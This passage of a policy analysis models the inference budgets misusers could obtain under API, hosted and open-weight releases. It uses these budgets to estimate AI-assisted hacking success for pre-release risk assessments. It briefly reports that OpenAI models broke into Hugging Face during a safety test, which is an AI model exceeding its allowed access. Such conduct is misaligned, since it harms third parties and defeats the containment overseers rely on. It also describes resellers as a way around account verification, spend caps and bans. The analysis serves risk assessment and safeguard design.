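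Saving money this way is reasonable in a study that compares agents, but it becomes a problem when a misuse assessment quotes the success rate as though a misuser would have to stop at the same point.

Even a rich evaluator can spend less on each task than a poor misuser, because the evaluator has to cover many tasks. If E is the evaluator's total budget, N the number of tasks, m the number of models and k the number of attempts at each task, the average amount available per attempt is

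c = E / (N × m × k)

An evaluator with $100,000 who tests five models on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, can spend $10 per attempt, or $100 per model on each task. A novice with $1,000 who cares about a single target can spend all of it on that target, which is ten times what the evaluator can spend on one model and one task.

Researchers can report what a misuser would pay separately from what they spent themselves. *Beyond Success Rate* let agents buy historical records of who had registered a website, at $1.29 each. The researchers stored the records to avoid buying any of them twice, but still charged every agent the full price. The reported cost therefore reflects what a new user would pay, but it isn't the full cost of an operation because it leaves out servers and the time human analysts spent reviewing the results.

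Evaluators can also have more compute and better access than a misuser. The EU Code requires developers to give their evaluation teams adequate compute and suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Those teams don't have to open accounts, get past a classifier or replace banned accounts. A test that gives such a version 1,000 attempts measures what the model can do. If only vetted customers can use the model, the result is very little evidence of what a stranger who can't get an account could do with it.

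## How should the assumed budget differ by release mode?

An assessment should assume the most inference that a plausible misuser could get under the planned release, and should also show what happens if the limits on inference fail. None of the official guidance discussed above gives a full procedure for this, so the procedure below and the assumed budgets and reassessment triggers that follow from it are proposals, except for points credited to a named source.

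1. Choose a misuser, with a purse and a deadline.
2. Ask whether more inference would help that person cause the harm in question.
3. Find the binding limit for the release mode and convert it into a number of attempts.
4. Test the model up to that budget, or until its results stop improving.
5. Repeat the calculation with each control failing.

### Choosing the misuser

Suppose a misuser has $30,000 and three calendar months, and wants to use an AI agent to break into a company's network. The $30,000 is the upper limit for a novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Each attempt costs $10, the average for AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. Suppose also that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (an invented figure), that attempts are independent, and that the misuser can tell when one has worked.

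The developer should write these assumptions down before it tests the model. Otherwise it could assume a poorer misuser after seeing a worrying result. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compares this to registering a medical trial's analysis plan in advance. Zhang describes misusers by six attributes, including money and time. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and $30,000 falls in the second tier, which has an upper limit of $50,000. Nearly all of the 40 European terrorist plots in one study that Zhang uses cost less than that limit.

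The tiers are too wide to serve as assumed budgets, though. At $10 an attempt, the second tier covers 100 to 5,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success ranges from 10% to 99%. An assessor has to choose a figure within the tier and justify it.

Three months is a reasonable deadline for a planned attack. Zhang reports that, of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter took up to 20 days to plan and another quarter took 21 to 95 days. (In the same passage, Zhang calls 20 to 95 days the interquartile range, which would cover half the cases rather than a quarter.) For hacking, Zhang uses the time intruders spend inside a network before anyone notices them, a median of 14 days in 2025. This excludes preparation, and Zhang treats both sets of figures as rough proxies.

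The misuser's deadline matters most when a monthly spending cap is the binding limit. One of Zhang's example profiles is a criminal group with between $50,000 and $1 million but no more than a week. With one account in Anthropic's Start tier, the group could spend $500, or $1,000 if a new month began during the week. API caps therefore restrict a rich misuser with little time much more than a poor one who can wait.

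### Does more inference help?

A larger inference budget usually helps with hacking, because an attacker can check whether an exploit worked. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* points out that ransomware brings in over $1 billion a year, which gives criminals a reason to invest in computing power.

Where the misuser can't check the results, the assessor should give less weight to retries. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. This raised success by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best of several answers recovered much of this difference on some benchmarks. A misuser without an automatic check can therefore still benefit from retries, but a 3,000-attempt budget would help them far less.

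### Finding the binding limit

For an API with a monthly spend cap, and before allowing for bans,

attempts = the smaller of B / c and n × C × m / c

B is the money the misuser has, c is the cost of an attempt, n is the number of accounts, C is the monthly spending cap on each account, and m is the number of calendar months. One Start account allows $500 a month, or $1,500 over three months. That pays for 150 attempts, with a 14% chance of at least one success.

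If Anthropic promotes the account to Scale, where the cap is $200,000 a month, the misuser's budget becomes the binding limit. It covers 3,000 attempts, which give a 95% chance of success. Someone who runs downloaded weights at the same cost can also make 3,000 attempts.

The timing of the promotion hardly matters. A misuser who stays in Start for two months still has $29,000 left, and Scale's cap would let them spend all of it in the third month. But if Anthropic starts the account in its lower Evaluation tier, the first month could allow fewer than 50 attempts.

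The table applies the same purse, deadline and price to each release mode.

| Release mode | Binding limit | Evidence for it | Assumed budget | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | the developer's approval | approval records, and trial applications by a red team | none for a stranger; up to the customer's own limit for an insider | a hijacked account, a dishonest employee or looser vetting |
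| Public API or subscription | the monthly cap until promotion, then the purse | published tiers, promotion records, and tests of how easily people get more accounts | 150 attempts if records show that promotion and extra accounts are rare; otherwise 3,000 | a higher cap, faster promotion, resellers or stolen accounts |
| Open weights hosted by others | the purse | prices and account rules at several hosts | 3,000 attempts | a cheaper host, or hosts that share lists of banned customers |
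| Downloaded weights | the purse, or hardware for a very rich misuser | measured speeds and rental prices | 3,000 attempts today, plus an allowance for later years | cheaper hardware, better agent software or a retrained version |

The public API row has two figures because providers differ. OpenAI customers can buy their way to the highest standard tier, so an assessor should assume a misuser can spend their whole budget there. Anthropic doesn't let customers pay to move up a tier, and it could justify using 150 if its records showed that few new customers reach the Scale tier within three months or hold several accounts. An outsider who can't see those records should use 3,000.

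With hosted open weights, a misuser may not need an account at each host. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* ran both of its models through OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives one account access to many hosts. This makes switching hosts easier, but it also lets the intermediary ban someone from all of them at once.

### Testing up to the budget

An evaluator can stop early if extra tokens no longer help. AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its allowance grows. For their plateau test, McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain over the last doubling of tokens:

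g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Their threshold for g, 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, counts a curve as nearly flat if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, run five times each, give 355 runs, so one extra success adds 0.28 points. A model's curve is therefore nearly flat only if no more than one run succeeded in the second half of its allowance. On a much smaller set of tasks, a curve could look flat by chance.

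This test finds the point at which a longer attempt stops helping, but not how many attempts to make. *When Agents Slow Down* offers a way to choose between a longer attempt and more attempts. It scores results on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Taking the best of ten fresh attempts adds 400 points, so a longer session is the better use of tokens only while spending ten times as many tokens on it adds more than 400 points.

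Rare successes cause a harder problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an evaluator who runs 150 attempts will see no successes 86% of the time. Even 3,000 attempts would all fail 5% of the time. Seeing no successes with the same budget as the misuser therefore does not rule out success by the misuser, who could be luckier. To show with 95% confidence that someone with 3,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator would need about 85,000 failures in a row, which would cost $850,000.

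Few evaluators could pay for that on a single task, but they can learn more from each run by recording partial progress, as AISI does with the 32 steps of The Last Ones. If every run stalls at step 11, evaluators can see how far the model is from success, which a list of failures wouldn't show. AISI is also developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, but it hasn't yet shown how reliable the forecasts are.

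### When a control fails

The next table keeps the $30,000 misuser and changes one thing at a time.

| What happens | Money available for inference | Attempts | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bans the account after $100, and the misuser can't return | $100 | 10 | 1% |
| One Start account lasts three calendar months | $1,500 | 150 | 14% |
| The misuser's 90 days touch four calendar months | $2,000 | 200 | 18% |
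| Anthropic promotes the account to Build after a month | $2,500 | 250 | 22% |
| The misuser holds five Start accounts | $7,500 | 750 | 53% |
| Anthropic promotes the account to Scale | $30,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| The misuser steals access worth as much as the Mexican company lost | $82,314 | about 8,200 | nearly 100% |

A 90-day period can span four monthly caps. If it begins on 31 January, it ends on 30 April (29 April in a leap year), and the cap resets three times in between.

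Several controls can also fail for the same reason. Someone who buys access from a reseller of the kind Hou and colleagues describe avoids account verification, the spend cap and bans at once. If an assessor gives each of these three controls a 10% chance of failing and treats the failures as independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if one misuser in ten buys from a reseller, the true chance is at least 10%. An assessor should therefore treat buying from a reseller as a single scenario in which all three controls fail together.

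### A purse of $1 million

One Scale account allows $600,000 of spending over three calendar months, enough for 60,000 attempts at $10 each. A misuser with $1 million and downloaded weights could make 100,000 attempts at the same price. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, both are nearly certain to succeed at least once. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per attempt, the API customer has a 45% chance of succeeding and the person with the weights has a 63% chance.

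The difference is also small if the misuser spends the money on longer attempts. On AISI's hypothetical curve, which rises by about 5 points per doubling, going from $600,000 to $1 million adds about 4 points, while going from $1,500 to $30,000 adds over 20. A second Scale account would remove the difference. Hardware wouldn't be much of an obstacle for the misuser with the weights. At the speed used earlier for GLM-5.2, eight servers with eight GPUs each could finish 100,000 attempts in three months.

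All of this depends on reaching Scale. A millionaire with one Start account can spend only $1,500, like anyone else. But they could afford to set up a convincing company and pay for enough ordinary use to build up a history, so an assessor shouldn't count on Anthropic keeping them at Start.

Against this misuser, the main advantage of an API is that the provider can see 60,000 attempts and act on them. If the provider closed the Scale account after the first month, the chance of reaching the harder goal would fall from 45% to 18%. Evidence about detection is therefore much more useful here than evidence about caps.

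### Other prices and weaker models

The $10 price is probably too low for a complete network attack. *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a post on the personal blog techtrenches.dev, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre puts a full attempt on AISI's simulated network at around £65, or roughly $85. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* provides two of the lower prices below, and the $24.70 is the earlier estimate for Claude Opus 5.5. The table holds the chance of success at 0.1% at every price, although the more expensive runs are often longer and may succeed more often.

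| Cost of an attempt | Attempts for $1,500 | Chance of a success | Attempts for $30,000 | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.82 | 532 | 41% | 10,638 | nearly 100% |
| $10 | 150 | 14% | 3,000 | 95% |
| $14.56 | 103 | 10% | 2,060 | 87% |
| $24.70 | 61 | 6% | 1,215 | 70% |
| $85 | 18 | 2% | 353 | 30% |

The cap makes the most difference, in percentage points, at the middle prices. Even a capped account can buy many attempts when they are very cheap, and the full budget doesn't buy many when they are expensive.

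A small difference in percentage points can still matter if there are many misusers. If each attempt costs $10 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a misuser with a capped account has a 0.15% chance of succeeding, and one who can spend the full budget has a 3% chance. Among 1,000 such misusers, the expected number who succeed rises from about 1.5 to about 30.

The comparison so far has been between an API model and a downloaded model of equal ability. If the downloaded model is weaker, its user needs more attempts. With 3,000 attempts, the model would have to be 20 times less likely to succeed on each one (0.005% instead of 0.1%) before its user's overall chance of success fell to 14%, the same as for someone with a Start account. Once the API customer reaches Scale, the downloaded model's advantage in number of attempts disappears, and the stronger model is more dangerous.

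These figures also assume that the 0.1% chance per attempt applies to every network. If the model instead has a 10% chance per attempt against 1% of networks and no chance against the rest, a misuser targeting one particular network has a 1% chance of success with either 150 attempts or 3,000. Release mode would then barely matter to them, but it would still matter to someone willing to attack any company. Retrying may also become less useful as models improve. On all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues tested this, newer models tended to gain less from splitting their tokens among separate runs.

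### Worst-case or realistic access?

An assessor could give every model the open-weight budget instead of searching for a binding limit. API limits change, as when OpenAI raised its entry cap fivefold within about a month, and a misuser could get around them by buying thousands of accounts from resellers or stealing the weights. Libon and colleagues say that each of their threat models describes one provider's API at one point in time, so an assessment built on today's limits may soon be wrong. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that nobody can prepare for worst cases, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights, without testing the unprotected model.

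A common budget would also make results easier to compare. Zhang warns that two developers can seem to measure the same risk while assuming different misusers.

One argument for matching the budget to realistic access is that it avoids false alarms. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason. In the $30,000 example, a developer that tolerates a 30% chance of success would withhold a model because of the 95% figure, even if nearly every misuser were limited to one Start account and a 14% chance. Companies that could have used the model to find their own weaknesses would lose access to it. A developer whose API model gets the open-weight budget regardless also has less reason to pay for identity checks or faster bans, because neither would improve its result.

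Supporters of the worst-case budget can reply that the realistic budget relies on the provider's records. The provider earns money from the release, outsiders can't check its figures, and a mistake may be discovered only after an attack. These are good reasons to let auditors see the records and to use the worst-case budget wherever records are missing, but they are weaker reasons to ignore records that an auditor has checked.

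Large tests also raise practical problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are straining evaluators, some of whom get far less time with a model before its release. It also reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Longer runs give an agent more time to do something like this, so tests with larger budgets need stronger containment.

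Evaluators don't need a separate test for each budget, however. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends applying lower token limits to completed runs, so that the model and the task stay the same. Evaluators can therefore use one set of long runs to find the success rate at every smaller limit, and use those rates in the calculation for both 150 attempts and 3,000. A weakness of this method is that an agent might have worked differently if it had known it had fewer tokens.

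With the same measurements in hand, the two sides still disagree about how often misusers escape the limits. If q is the share who do,

overall chance = (1 − q) × 14% + q × 95%

The result reaches 30% when q is about 20%. A developer with that threshold therefore has to show that fewer than one in five misusers can get promoted, open many accounts or find a reseller. Tests with trial accounts could provide evidence on this. (An assessor should average the chances of success and not the budgets. With q at 20%, the average budget is 720 attempts, which would wrongly suggest a chance of 51%.)

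It is most sensible to measure every model at the open-weight budget, but to base API release decisions on realistic access and a stated value for q. The developer should publish both results. Stolen weights need a separate estimate because the chance of theft depends on the developer's security, not on how many accounts a stranger can open.

### Decisions that a developer can and can't revise

If an API assessment proves too optimistic, the provider can lower a cap, strengthen a classifier or withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around this ability to make corrections. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing its safeguards after release, partly because many more people are then looking for weaknesses, and corrects any problem within a month. Corrections can't undo earlier harm, but they limit further harm, so an API assessment only has to hold until the next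 review.

A developer that publishes weights has to get the decision right for as long as people might use them. As an example with invented rates, suppose the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt on the day of release, and the cost of an attempt then halves every year.

| Time | Attempts for $30,000 | Chance of a success | Chance if better software doubles the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
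| Release day | 3,000 | 3% | not applicable |
| After one year | 6,000 | 6% | 11% |
| After two years | 12,000 | 11% | 21% |
| After three years | 24,000 | 21% | 38% |

A developer that tested only at release-day prices would have published a model with a 3% risk and could do little when the risk reached 38%. AISI expects falling token prices to make large budgets more accessible. McFadyen and colleagues note that task-specific software can substantially change what the same model achieves.

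It is harder to say how many years the budget should cover. Open weights stay usable indefinitely, but few misusers will choose an old model once a better open one costs about the same to run. This suggests looking ahead a few years at most. But if other developers stop publishing stronger models because they have become too dangerous, this one could remain the best available for much longer. Defenders also fix the flaws that the model could exploit, which may lower its chance of success in hacking, but vulnerabilities in human biology are much harder to fix.

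According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories of the EU Code use risk tiers with safety margins. For an open release, part of that margin should cover future prices and tools. In the example, allowing for three years means testing as though the misuser had 24,000 attempts, each twice as likely to succeed. Offering the model through an API first would help the developer estimate costs and see what misusers try, but it would not show what they could do by retraining the weights.

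### When to reassess

A developer should repeat an API assessment when something could change its conclusion. The threshold for these triggers is a doubling. This is a judgement, and the threshold could reasonably be stricter for a model close to its risk limit.

- The cost of an attempt falls by half, or a new agent doubles the success rate with the same model.
- A change to the tiers at least doubles what a new customer can spend before the deadline. In the example, a Start cap of $10,000 a month would release the entire purse.
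- The provider finds a misuser who used more inference than the assessment assumed, or a reseller offering the model to strangers.
- A jailbreak starts to work on most requests, or the provider weakens or removes a safeguard.
- The developer adds a sales channel with different limits, or plans to publish the weights.
- Someone may have stolen the weights. The developer should then switch to the budget for downloaded weights without waiting for proof.

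Small changes can add up without reaching any of these thresholds. A 30% fall in price and a 40% rise in the success rate together double the expected number of successes. A review every three months or so would catch this.

The provider controls its tiers, safeguards and sales channels, so it should reassess before changing them. In the $30,000 example, a month's delay would be far too long, because a Scale customer producing Opus 5.5 output at full speed could spend the whole $30,000 in under 13 hours.

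A new model is also a reason to reassess, but the developer shouldn't assume that the old one no longer matters. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a misuser may prefer an older model that is still available. Forecasts also need a large budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI estimated that progress in hacking was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

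The developer has fewer options when the same triggers occur for a model whose weights are already public. It can warn maintainers of vulnerable software, ask hosts to stop offering the model, and use the new result when deciding whether to publish the next model's weights.
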